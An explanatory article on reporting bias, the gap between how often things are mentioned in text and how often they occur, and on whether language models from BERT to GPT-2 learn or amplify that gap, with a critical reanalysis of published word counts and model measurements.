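# Reporting bias in text and what language models learn from it about the world

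## What reporting bias is and how a language model could learn it

In natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, reporting bias is the gap between how often people mention something in text and how often it happens or holds in the world. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme counted words on the web and found "murdered" more often than "breathed", even though people breathe all day and very few commit murder. The term covers events, such as breaths and crashes, and properties, such as the colour of a banana.

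The term "reporting bias" has other uses in medicine. Epidemiologists use it for patients who withhold information about themselves, such as how much they smoke. In the literature on clinical trials, it refers to researchers who publish favourable results and leave the rest unpublished. In both cases, somebody withholds information that a reader needed. Reporting bias in text requires no concealment. A writer who never mentions that her friend has two legs misleads nobody, because her readers assume it. The omission becomes a problem for a computer program that has only text to learn from, because it does not share that background knowledge.

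### Text frequency, world frequency and reporting rate

Three quantities describe the gap. World frequency is how often an event or property actually occurs, as official statistics or direct observation measure it. Text frequency is how often it comes up in a corpus, meaning a large collection of text that researchers use for counting or for training a model. The reporting rate is the number of mentions per actual occurrence. By definition, then:

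text frequency = world frequency × reporting rate

Reporting bias exists because the reporting rate varies. If the rate were the same for everything, counting words in a corpus would be enough to show the relative frequency of things in the world. The rate can also exceed one, since a single notorious murder may produce thousands of articles, and it includes mentions of events that never happened, such as murders in novels. Gordon and Van Durme note that the idiom "when pigs fly" led their own extraction program to output the claim that pigs may fly.

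An invented example shows why the variation matters. Two towns each have a newspaper that covers house fires and burst pipes for a year.

| Town | Event | World frequency | Reporting rate | Text frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | House fires | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| A | Burst pipes | 400 | 0.125 | 50 |
| B | House fires | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| B | Burst pipes | 25 | 2 | 50 |

In town A, pipes burst twenty times as often as houses burn. In town B they burst half as often. The two archives nevertheless contain the same number of mentions of each event, and somebody who only counts mentions cannot tell the towns apart. In general, for events 1 and 2,

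(text 1 ÷ text 2) = (world 1 ÷ world 2) × (rate 1 ÷ rate 2)

The archive supplies the left-hand side, which is 2 in both towns. The right-hand side has two unknowns, so each guess about the reporting rates gives a different answer about the world. A bigger archive would not help, because ten years of the same coverage would give 1,000 mentions against 500, and the ratio would still be 2. Another kind of information would help, such as the fire brigade's log or an article that quotes the brigade's total for the year. People who judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic, run a similar risk of error.

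### Why speakers leave out the obvious

The standard explanation for unequal reporting rates comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity in which people fit what they say to a shared purpose. He sorts the resulting rules into four categories: quantity, quality, relation and manner. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Grice compares this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

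Similarly, a listener who hears "banana" already pictures a yellow one, so "yellow" adds nothing, while "green" adds that the fruit is not ripe. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that writers mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when its colour varies. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that "yellow banana" is a less likely two-word sequence than "green banana".

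Stating the obvious can also mislead. In one of Grice's examples, a man asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank and hears that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark is true, but it is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, so the listener starts to look for a reason why anybody would say it. Grice had doubts about the "no more" half of his maxim, though. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, and that the separate rule of being relevant might already exclude the surplus. Under either rule, speakers tend to leave the obvious unsaid.

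Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, put the idea into an equation. In their model, a speaker who has already said x goes on to say y with a probability proportional to

exp(α · I(y | x) − c(y))

Here I(y | x) is the information that y gives a listener who has heard x, c(y) is a penalty for saying y (its length, for example), and α sets the weight of information relative to the penalty. When the listener can already infer y, the information term is zero and only the penalty remains. The speaker then chooses y less often than an equally long sentence that tells the listener something new.

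Gordon and Van Durme add a motive that Grice's account lacks: people write about what interests them. They suggest that the more people value something, the more they report it, even when it is no surprise. A report on a forest fire in California covers the homes destroyed and the people killed but includes little about chipmunks. Rarity alone is also not enough to get something reported. A scratch on the left bicep may well be less common than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone writes about one. If this is right, the reporting rate depends on both how surprising something is and how much people care about it, so a corpus reflects what its writers care about as well as what happened. The rate would also differ between genres, since sports and business pages over-report different things. Gordon and Van Durme offer all of this as hypotheses with examples and do not test each one.

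### What training rewards

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of words. Its developers usually train it in two stages. During pretraining, they feed it a very large amount of text, have it predict a word from the context, and adjust it so that the word written there gets a higher probability. Many models predict the next word, while others, such as BERT, an early model from 2018, predict a word that the developers have hidden. During post-training, they train the model further on examples of good responses, and often on ratings of its own responses, which shapes how it answers people.

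The pretraining penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that writers fill the gap in "a ___ banana lay in the bowl" with "green" 60 times in 100 and with "yellow" 40 times. If the model gives "green" the probability q and "yellow" the rest, its average penalty is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

The penalty is smallest at q = 0.6, where it is about 0.67. Suppose only 5% of the bananas in real bowls are green. A model that used this true share, q = 0.05, would have a penalty of about 1.82, and further training would move it back towards 0.6, because the penalty is calculated only from sentences about bananas.

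Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining as the statistical task of estimating a probability distribution from samples. They say the optimal model would match the distribution of its training text exactly, but would need a prohibitive amount of data. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain that a perfect learner's probabilities equal the frequencies of events only if its training text reports those events faithfully and in their true proportions. Ordinary text does not, partly because of reporting bias. Better learning therefore does not remove the bias by itself, because it brings the model closer to the text.

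For some purposes that is the right result. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a parser, a program that works out the grammar of sentences, needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats actually meow.

### Why distorted beliefs do not follow automatically

A language model need not represent the world as full of murders and green bananas, because the banana calculation concerned only one gap in one kind of sentence. The same corpus will have encyclopedia articles, mortality tables and sentences that begin "Most bananas are", and a perfect learner reproduces the word frequencies in those contexts too. It can give "green" a high probability in the fruit-bowl sentence and "yellow" a high probability after "Most bananas are" without contradiction, since writers do the same. How well real models do this has to be tested. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify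 reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) conclude from tests on object colours that very large text-only models can overcome some reporting bias of the kind that comes from words appearing near each other.

Writers also reveal what is normal while talking about something else. Gordon and Van Durme collect several such constructions. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that glasses often break when they fall, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them. These hints vary in strength. A sentence about a blue pencil shows that pencils are probably not always blue, but it doesn't indicate how many are yellow.

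Omission can carry information as well. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that an ideal model of text by their redundancy-avoiding speakers would still encode which sentences entail which, where x entails y if y is true whenever x is. Someone who has written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat". Because speakers skip what already follows, the skipping shows what follows. Precisely, x entails y exactly when

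p(xy) ÷ p(x$) = p(yy) ÷ p(y$)

where p is the probability of a text and $ marks its end. In words, y is then as redundant after x as it is after itself.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The researchers could detect entailment well above chance on broad collections of sentence pairs, but with the sign reversed. Sentences that already followed from the text before them were more likely, although the theory predicted they would be less likely. This is probably because people repeat themselves more than Grice's rule allows. In six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sampled sentences followed from the five sentences before them, whereas the strict model predicts at most about one in 100,000. So writers under-report the obvious but don't leave it out altogether, and models pick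 up some of the resulting pattern. These results are about entailment, though, and don't show that a model can work out how often bananas are green.

### Two ways to read a model

The other complication is that there are two quite different measures of what a model has learned. The first is its string probability, the probability it assigns to a word or sentence, read directly from the model. The second is its stated estimate, the answer it writes when asked outright how common or likely something is.

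*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) showed that testing a model's knowledge of language directly from its word probabilities can give different results from asking it a question. For example, a direct test might give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, while a prompt would quote the same words and ask which word is most likely to come next. Across six models, all now old, the answers to questions did not match the direct probabilities, and agreement got worse as the question moved further from plain word prediction. The direct probabilities generally did as well on the tasks or better.

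Hu and Levy held that a model which performed the question task perfectly would give identical probabilities both ways. Wagner and Abend disagree, and their objection seems right. If writers continue the phrase with "are" 80% of the time, the best answer to the question is "are" every time, so the difference between 80% and 100% is not a failure. They give the example of a coin that lands heads six times in ten. The string probability of "heads" reflects how people write about coins, and models commonly lean towards "heads" anyway. A model that has to predict the next toss should always answer heads, and should answer 0.6 only if asked for the probability itself.

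Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants a model's probability for an event should ask the model to state it. Their argument is persuasive about what each number is supposed to represent, but it does not make stated estimates accurate. They concede that such estimates are often poorly calibrated, meaning that things to which a model gives a 70% chance do not turn out true 70% of the time. String probabilities are also flawed as a measure of an event's probability, because one event has many wordings. Probability is divided among phrases such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", so a low figure for one of them need not mean that the model treats the event as unlikely. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly treats the probability of a phrase and a probability that the model prints as text as separate channels.

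A claim that a model has learned reporting bias therefore raises three questions:

- How far does the text depart from the world? The answer needs a world frequency from outside the corpus, and for many everyday events nobody has measured one.
- Does the model follow the text? It may match the text frequencies, come closer to the world than they do, or depart from the world further still, which researchers call amplification.
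- By which measure? A model can rank "green banana" above "yellow banana" as a string and still write, when a user asks, that most bananas are yellow.

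## Word counts on the web: murders, breaths and plane crashes

Researchers ran into reporting bias before large language models existed, while trying to give computers common sense. A program that answers questions or makes plans needs to know that people sleep daily and that dropped glasses often break. The staff of a project called Cyc wrote such facts down by hand, but this takes a lot of work, so by 2013 most researchers extracted them from text instead. To filter out bad claims, they usually counted how often each claim appeared and treated the more frequent ones as more likely to be true.

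Gordon and Van Durme argue against this assumption, though they grant that counting often works. KNEXT, a program that extracts general knowledge from text, had produced 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and only 126 of the reverse. But it had also produced "A person may have eyes" 934,721 times and "A person may have a spleen" only 1,568 times, although nearly everybody has both. They also cite a story from Douglas Lenat, the founder of Cyc, about how the system once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from earlier times in its database were famous.

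### The counts

Gordon and Van Durme took their counts from two sources, the larger of which was Google's *Web 1T 5-gram Version 1* (Brants and Franz, 2006). It lists how often sequences of one to five English words (n-grams) occur on the web. According to Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You*, the company processed 1,024,908,267,229 words of text and left out words that appeared fewer than 200 times. The data set has no sentences longer than five words, so a researcher who looks up "murdered" can't check who murdered whom or whether it happened in a novel.

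The other source was KNEXT itself. It works out the grammar of each sentence, turns the phrases into simple logical statements, and replaces particular people and things with general classes. A sentence about one woman's eyes becomes "A person may have eyes". The word "may" is deliberately weak because one instance shows only that something is possible. The researchers used a database of 73 million distinct statements from news, blogs, Wikipedia, old books and general collections of English, and counted how many times KNEXT extracted each one.

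| Word or phrase | Web count | KNEXT extractions |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 | 179,395 |
| blinked | 390,692 | 21,973 |
| spoke | 11,577,917 | 372,042 |

On the web, "murdered" is almost four times as common as "breathed", but in KNEXT's output breathing is more common than murder. This is partly because KNEXT discards statements about murder that don't mention a victim. Gordon adds in his 2014 doctoral thesis, *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text*, that the grammar software systematically misread "murdered" as a passive, even in active sentences such as "Brutus murdered Caesar". KNEXT therefore probably undercounts murders.

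The web count errs in the opposite direction because it matches the word alone, so it includes "she was murdered" and "the murdered man". "Breathed" has few uses of that kind, and "breathing" isn't counted at all. The ratio of four to one therefore partly reflects English grammar. Still, even KNEXT's figures come to about two murders for every five breaths, which is far from the true ratio.

Some of the other rows have similar problems. People exhale as often as they inhale, yet "inhaled" is nearly six times as common, perhaps because of medical phrases such as "inhaled steroids". The count for "was late" must include many sentences about the hour ("it was late") rather than a person. KNEXT counts only people here, and its contrast is even larger, at 31,168 to 14.

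Gordon and Van Durme found the same pattern in outcomes. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race" together occur only 22,512 times, so embarrassment about losing might explain only part of the gap. "Won the academy award" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times, although there are more nominees than winners.

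In his thesis, Gordon also compared the number of web results for "lives in" each city with the city's population. Mentions fell furthest short of population for cities in countries where English is not the main language. English speakers write more about places where English speakers live, so this gap has little to do with surprise. New York also had fewer mentions relative to its population than London, Toronto and Detroit, and Gordon suggests that people there often name the borough or neighbourhood instead.

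### Crashes per mention

In their 2013 paper, Gordon and Van Durme give official real-world frequencies only for vehicle crashes. They compared figures for travel in the United States in 2006 with web counts for "car crash", "car accident" and the equivalent phrases for motorcycles and planes. Dividing the number of mentions by the number of crashes gives a reporting rate for each type of vehicle.

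| Vehicle | Miles per crash | Crashes | Web mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 387,562 | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 122,209 | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 79,746,988 | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

Per mile traveled, motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes, but someone judging by the number of mentions would guess that plane crashes are more common.

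Only the comparison between the rates in the last column is meaningful, and by these figures the rate for planes is about 18,000 times the rate for cars. The 7,300 for planes is not the number of mentions that a typical crash led to, because the web pages cover many countries and years, and some are about films or novels, while the crashes are those of one country in one year. Even the comparison assumes that the ratio of car crashes to plane crashes is roughly the same in other places and years.

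It also depends on what counts as a plane crash. Gordon and Van Durme say they included any event in which the plane was damaged, but 83 is too low for that. *Annual Statistics Show Continued Improvement in Aviation Safety* (2007), a release from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, lists 31 accidents in 2006 for major airlines, 54 for on-demand flights such as air taxis, 3 for commuter services and 1,515 for general aviation, which includes private flying. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Accidents by Mode* gives the same total, 1,603. The figure of 83 must leave out private flying, although people writing about a private plane that crashed surely call it a plane crash. With 1,603 accidents, the rate falls to about 380 mentions per crash, which is still more than 900 times the rate for cars.

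A plane crash can also kill many people at once, so deaths are worth counting too. The NTSB's figures for 2006 add up to 766 aviation deaths. A US government table, *Transportation Accidents, Deaths, and Injuries*, gives about 17,800 deaths among car occupants and 4,800 among motorcyclists. That makes roughly 790 mentions per death for planes, 98 for cars and 56 for motorcycles. The gap between planes and cars shrinks from a factor of 18,000 to a factor of about 8, and motorcycles drop below cars.

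The right measure of the bias depends on the question. The rate per crash shows how far text would mislead someone trying to estimate how often planes crash. The rate per death better shows whether writers pay equal attention to equal losses, and by that measure their coverage is much less lopsided than the original table suggests.

Gordon and Van Durme say they set out only to demonstrate that significant reporting bias exists. They did not try to measure it in general, which would require real-world frequencies for every kind of event and property that one might want to learn about. They chose the examples themselves, and a striking contrast makes a better example than a dull one. A random sample of events might include many for which counting works tolerably well, but the paper does not show how many. The web counts also mix news, fiction, song lyrics and idiom, and Google did not remove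 duplicate pages, so a notice copied by thousands of sites was counted thousands of times.

In an earlier study, Van Durme and colleagues had people judge a sample of 480 of KNEXT's statements. Statements that KNEXT had found at least twice were rated higher on average than those it had found once, but further repetition made no difference. The ratings measured whether the statements were acceptable as general knowledge, not how often the events happen, but they are still a fairly direct test of the assumption that statements found more often are more likely to be true.

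### Five hypotheses about what people report

Gordon and Van Durme then offer five hypotheses about where the distortion comes from:

1. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it". People do say "I crashed my car. It was totalled", because the damage might have been slight.
2. The more people value something, the more likely they are to give information about it, even if it is no surprise.
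3. People seldom mention trivial things, even unusual ones.
4. The bias varies by genre. Encyclopedias differ from fiction, and the *National Enquirer* over-reports different events from the *Wall Street Journal*.
5. Some basic knowledge doesn't get stated at all, because people are born with it or pick it up before they learn to talk. Nobody needs to read that people can't walk through walls, or that they can't grab things that are out of reach. The same goes for much of what words mean, such as that dying entails becoming dead.

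In the second hypothesis, "value" means something close to how much people care. It can't mean approval, because the forest-fire example includes burned homes and dead residents. A report on the fire would also mention the loss of some members of a rare species, but hardly anyone counts the deer killed. Both numbers would be informative, since a reader doesn't know either in advance, but the reporter includes the one that matters to people.

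Their other example, hair colour, is less convincing. Writers mention brown hair 594,997 times and red hair 382,989 times, so they mention brown hair often even though it is extremely common, and red hair far more than its share. But a listener who has never met the person doesn't know that their hair is brown, so the maxim of quantity could explain the mention without appealing to value.

The counts for body parts seem a better test, although Gordon and Van Durme use them only to show that the bias exists. In the web data, "eye" or "eyes" follows "his", "her", "my" or "your" 18,455,030 times and "spleen" does so 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to 1. Nearly everyone has both and nobody finds either surprising, so surprise can't explain the gap. The obvious candidate explanation is that people notice eyes, look into them and tell stories about them, while most never think about their spleen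 unless it causes trouble. It is less clear whether "value" is the right name for this. Idioms such as "keep your eye on" also add to the count for eyes.

Most of the paper's other contrasts can't show whether people write about events because they care about them or because the events are surprising. Murders and plane crashes are rare and terrible, and winning is usually rarer than losing and more welcome. A proper test would compare events that are equally common but matter to different degrees, which the paper doesn't do. The hypothesis has since become more important because it is a natural starting point for the argument that text distorts what models treat as important as well as what they treat as common.

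### Reading what writers take for granted

Gordon and Van Durme see "no silver bullet" for correcting the bias, but they have several suggestions. One is to look for knowledge in what writers presuppose. "I forgot the money to buy groceries" is about forgetting, but it only makes sense if people use money to buy groceries. Gordon later used this idea in a system called Lore. From phrases such as "both my legs" and "my other leg", Lore derived the claim that a person may have two legs, and repetition of such phrases strengthened the claim to all or most people.

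Another suggestion is to look for expectations that did not come true, as in "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" yields the rule that people who crash their cars may get hurt. Gordon's system searched for such rules using words like "but" and "yet", and researchers have since tried sentences of this kind on neural language models. However, the rules don't show how often an outcome happens, since "but" is appropriate whether glasses break nine times in ten or six times in ten.

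Passing references also reveal facts that people rarely state outright. "The man I met yesterday", for example, implies that people meet people. But these references are biased too, since Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

Gordon and Schubert (2012), in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies*, had already tried to estimate roughly how often things happen from text. People often use words like "daily" and "weekly" for things that are unusually frequent, as in their example of a news sentence about clashes between students and security forces that happened "almost daily". So they also searched for sentences like "Bob hasn't slept in two days". Somebody who writes this thinks that two days is a long time to go without sleep, and hardly anyone writes that Bob hasn't slept in two hours. References to the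 last or next occasion put an upper limit on how often something happens, because a person who showers every day would not say "I took a shower last year".

The program sorted the matches into intervals from hourly to yearly. Sentences about unusual gaps could be exaggerations, such as "I hadn't slept in weeks", so for these it started at the shortest interval and moved to the next only if the next had at least two-thirds as many matches. Suppose it found 30 complaints about hours without sleep, 90 about days and 20 about weeks. It would move from hours to days, because 90 is more than two-thirds of 30, and stop there, because 20 is less than two-thirds of 90. It then combined this result with the other two kinds of evidence to choose one interval.

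Two judges rated 200 of the results on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). Their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, between "lean towards agreement" and "unsure". Labelling everything "daily" scored 3.06 and 3.51, so the patterns do contain information about frequency, but the improvement is moderate. The judges also thought that 30 of 100 activities the program had classed as not regular could reasonably count as regular. Because they only said whether a frequency seemed reasonable to them, the test compared the program's answers with people's expectations, not with records of how often people do these things.

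### Working backwards from Grice

Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011), in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, assumed a mathematical model of what writers leave out to make up for what counts alone can't show. If a writer omits a fact that readers could infer, the omission is some evidence that the obvious inference is correct.

In their model, writers follow two main rules. They leave out what the reader can already infer, and they include whatever keeps the reader from inferring something false. For example, a news report called one man "an Egyptian-born Canadian". If it had said only that he was born in Egypt, readers would have assumed he was an Egyptian citizen, so the reporter added "Canadian".

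Since writers do not follow such rules strictly, each rule has a weight, and breaking a rule makes a possible state of affairs less probable without excluding it. The probability of a state of affairs ω, which includes both the facts and the mentions, is proportional to

exp(Σ wⱼ · nⱼ(ω))

where wⱼ is the weight of rule j and nⱼ(ω) is the number of cases in which ω satisfies it. The program sees only the mentions. It fills in the missing facts as well as the current weights allow, adjusts the weights to fit the completed data, and repeats the two steps until the weights settle.

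Sorower and colleagues tried this on three kinds of news and compared it with a standard method that treats omissions as random:

- In 55 reports of American football games, 98.2% named only the winner or only the loser as such, and none named both. If writers left facts out at random, the best estimate would be 47.9%. The Gricean model reconstructed every game that a system with the correct rules could reconstruct, and the standard method reconstructed half.
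- In 182 articles about people, reporters mentioned citizenship 583 times and birthplace 25 times. When the birthplace was missing, the Gricean model gave the correct answer a probability of 1.000, against 0.565 for the standard method.
- In 41 stories about hijacked ships, 16 gave both the country of the owner and the country of the flag. The two countries differed in 14 of the 16, which is just what one would expect if writers skip the second country when it is the same.

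Someone who looked only at ship stories that mention both the flag and the owner's country would conclude that the two almost never match, because writers tend to mention both when they differ.

The citizenship data fit the model less well. Only six articles gave both birthplace and citizenship, and the two matched in four of them, although the model predicts that writers will leave one out when they match. Six articles are too few to refute the model, but a probability of 1.000 looks too high, because reporters may omit a foreign birthplace that they don't know.

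The method also needs pairs of facts where the reader can infer one from the other. Gordon and Van Durme therefore describe this line of work as a solution to the part of the problem that comes from leaving out expected facts. It doesn't help with murders and breaths, because readers can't infer from a sentence about a murder how many people were breathing. Sorower and colleagues say that their framework could also include a preference for surprising, recent or salient facts, but they did not test this.

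Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking outside text for things that people hardly ever put into words. One could pay people to estimate how common the extracted facts are, or sample video. Nobody follows "John entered the room" with "He blinked. He breathed", but a camera would record some of what he did. They warn that without such sources, reporting bias may limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text.

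However, they did not think every program should correct for reporting bias. A program that reasons about the world can draw far more true conclusions than it can use, and text frequencies can help it choose among them. From the fact that John is a person, it could infer that he has skin cells, but it would be more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere, which are the kinds of things people write about.

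## How likely everyday and rare events look to language models

The count of a phrase that nobody has written is zero, but a language model assigns a probability to any sentence, because training adjusts one set of numbers to all of the text at once. From stories about hospitals, gyms and newborn babies, it could in principle learn that people breathe constantly, though few writers say so. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this by repeating Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons on the language models of the time. They concluded that the models contain facts that writers leave unstated, but also overestimate the likelihood of very rare events, which amplifies the bias of their training text.

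The main comparison used BERT, RoBERTa (a successor to BERT trained on web pages) and GPT-2, all small by present standards. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while the larger Llama 3 model in a 2025 study has 70 billion. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest, but researchers still cite the study as evidence that models reproduce or amplify reporting bias, a conclusion that depends heavily on the measure used.

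### Actions over a lifetime

Shwartz and Choi gave BERT and RoBERTa four sentences with a gap: "The person is ___", "The person ___", "People are ___" and "All people ___". GPT-2 can only continue a text, so they gave it only the words before the gap. For each verb, they kept the highest score across the sentences. They also grouped related words, so "inhale" and "exhale" counted as breathing.

For the world frequencies, they estimated how often each action happens to an American in a lifetime of 78.54 years. At 23,040 breaths a day, that makes 660 million breaths. Being murdered gets 0.00437, because one death in 229 is a murder. For the text frequencies, they went back to the Google n-grams and counted verbs after "person is", or after "person" alone if the longer phrase gave no results. They then divided each figure by the total for its source, which turned every source into a list of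 shares. Some of the rows are:

| Action | Times per life | World share | N-grams | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1.4 billion | 52.6% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Breathing | 660 million | 24.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Blinking | 344 million | 12.6% | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Eating | 86,001 | 0.003% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Getting married | 1.66 | almost 0 | 0.5% | 5.4% | 22.6% | 0.06% |
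| Dying | 1 | almost 0 | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Being murdered | 0.004 | almost 0 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

To compare whole lists, Shwartz and Choi used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is an action's true share and q is its share according to the text or a model, the divergence is the sum over all actions of

p × ln(p ÷ q)

The measure is zero when the two lists match and grows as they differ more. The reported values are 2.94 for the n-grams, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. By this measure, all three models match the world less closely than the n-grams do.

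### Whether the models amplify the bias

A simpler measure, the ratio of the score for being murdered to the score for breathing, gives a different result. The ratio is 8.5 in the n-grams, 9.7 in RoBERTa, 4.6 in GPT-2 and 2.5 in BERT, so RoBERTa amplifies the bias slightly, while BERT and GPT-2 reduce it. The true ratio is one murder to about 150 billion breaths, so all four sources overstate murder relative to breathing, by factors of about 380 billion to 1.5 trillion.

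Even these ratios are flawed, because Shwartz and Choi counted "killed" as a synonym of "murdered", and many people are killed in accidents. "Killed" also has its own row. If they summed the synonyms' scores, which seems likely from the numbers, we can subtract that row from murder's score. Murder then scores 1.1 times as high as breathing in the n-grams and 5.6 times as high in RoBERTa, but half as high in GPT-2 and less than a third as high in BERT.

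Another measure is the share of the total score that goes to rare events. Thirteen of the actions in the published table, from getting married to being abandoned at birth, happen fewer than two times in an average life, so their true share is practically zero.

| Measure | N-grams | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, as published | 2.94 | 3.77 | 3.08 | 3.77 |
| "Murdered" ÷ "breathing" | 8.5 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 4.6 |
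| The same without "killed" | 1.1 | 0.3 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| Share of the thirteen rare events | 67% | 44% | 83% | 3% |

RoBERTa is worse than the word counts in every row. BERT and GPT-2 are worse only by the published divergence.

Unlike the other measures, the divergence multiplies each action's term by its true share, and thinking, breathing and blinking make up 89% of the total. A model therefore does badly when it assigns too little to the most common actions, and it hardly matters which other actions get the rest. For example, RoBERTa's large score for dying contributes about minus eight billionths to the sum, and moving that whole score to being born would barely change the divergence.

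GPT-2's scores in the published table add up to only 4%. The rest probably belongs to talking, which is in Shwartz and Choi's list of synonyms but has no row in the table. This would explain how GPT-2 can have a high divergence even though it scores all thirteen rare events lower than the n-grams do.

The published divergences can be checked by assuming that talking, the missing row, has whatever share is missing from each column. Blinking has to be left out, because a score of zero for something that really happens makes the divergence infinite. The result is 3.77 for GPT-2 and 3.09 for RoBERTa, almost exactly as published, but only 1.08 for BERT, against 1.92 for the n-grams. BERT and the n-grams have nonzero scores for blinking, and including it raises their divergences to 1.63 and 2.58. The published 3.77 for BERT therefore looks like a mistake. If the table is right, BERT was closer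 to real-world frequencies than the n-grams were.

Some of Shwartz and Choi's comments don't fit their table. They suggest that BERT overestimates dying because it learned from Wikipedia, which has many entries on dead people. But every source overestimates dying, and BERT's score is about a quarter of the n-gram score. They also name thinking and breathing as actions for which the models do worse than the counts, though BERT does better on both.

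The world frequencies also have problems. Thinking makes up more than half of the total, but the figure of 50,000 thoughts a day comes from a website called Subliminal Pro, and it is unclear what would count as one thought. The figures for injuries (0.13 per life) and arrests (0.03) appear to be yearly rates, which would come to about 10 injuries and 2.5 arrests over a lifetime. These errors hardly affect the divergence, but they matter when measuring how much a model overestimates a particular event.

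Occurrences may also be the wrong thing to count. Sleep takes up a large part of life, but its share of events is only about 0.001% because most people sleep once a night. Similarly, the table counts weddings, but "The person is married" describes a state that can last for decades. RoBERTa's 22.6% for marriage is absurd as a share of events, but less so as a guess about what is true of somebody at a given moment.

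More importantly, the three models were not trained on the web pages that the n-gram counts came from. Without counts from the models' own training text, the comparison can't show whether a model added to the bias or reproduced it from training text that was more biased than those pages.

Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the models' scores are not frequencies, and say that people often use them as a stand-in for plausibility. However, somebody who writes "The person is" seldom continues with "breathing", so a low score for that word may be a good prediction about text. BERT's top completions of "The person ___" included "wins" and "died", at 11.4% each, while RoBERTa's top completion was "said".

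GPT-2's scores may not even predict text well. Its published top completions are the same after "The person" as after "The person is", and they begin with "let", "see" and "make", which are ungrammatical after either phrase.

### What happens next

Gordon and Van Durme also argued that writers mainly mention an outcome when it was uncertain. Shwartz and Choi therefore had models continue descriptions of ordinary events after the words "As a result,". When a man turned on the faucet, GPT (the predecessor of GPT-2) generated text in which the water "started running in a steady stream". In one continuation from the smallest GPT-2, a fire broke out, and in one from the largest, the man's blood sprayed everywhere. After a parking ticket, GPT had the man pay, while both versions of GPT-2 had him arrested in at least one continuation. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the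 models produced sensational outcomes.

Shwartz and Choi measured this with COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects with two possible answers each. In one question, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the possible effects are that she loses her appetite or that she pours milk into the bowl. They joined the event to each answer with a phrase such as "As a result," and counted the version with the lower prediction loss as the model's answer. Always choosing the position, first or second, that is more often correct would score 55%. GPT scored 59%, the small and large GPT-2 models 58% and 61%, and two versions of XLNet 55% and 43%.

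These accuracies are poor, but they provide little evidence about reporting bias. Pouring milk into a bowl of cereal is neither rare nor newsworthy, and it is the wrong answer only because a bug wouldn't cause someone to do it. A model could fail the test because it can't connect causes and effects, even if its training text reported events in proportion to how often they happen.

Shwartz and Choi also tried learning from disappointed expectations. If losing one's appetite is the normal result, then "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite" should be a natural sentence. When they added sentences like this to the comparison, accuracy fell for four of the five models whose scores they report and rose for the fifth, the small GPT-2, from 58% to 59%.

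The reason appears to be that the models handle negation poorly. One model wrongly ranked as plausible a sentence about a cook who ran out of onions, "Yet, for some reason the cook's eyes did not water". Onions are associated with watering eyes, and the model gave too little weight to the onions being gone and the eyes staying dry. Other researchers had found the same weakness in BERT-like models, which could produce the claim that birds can't fly. The failure therefore shows a limit of those models, but not whether such sentences contain useful information.

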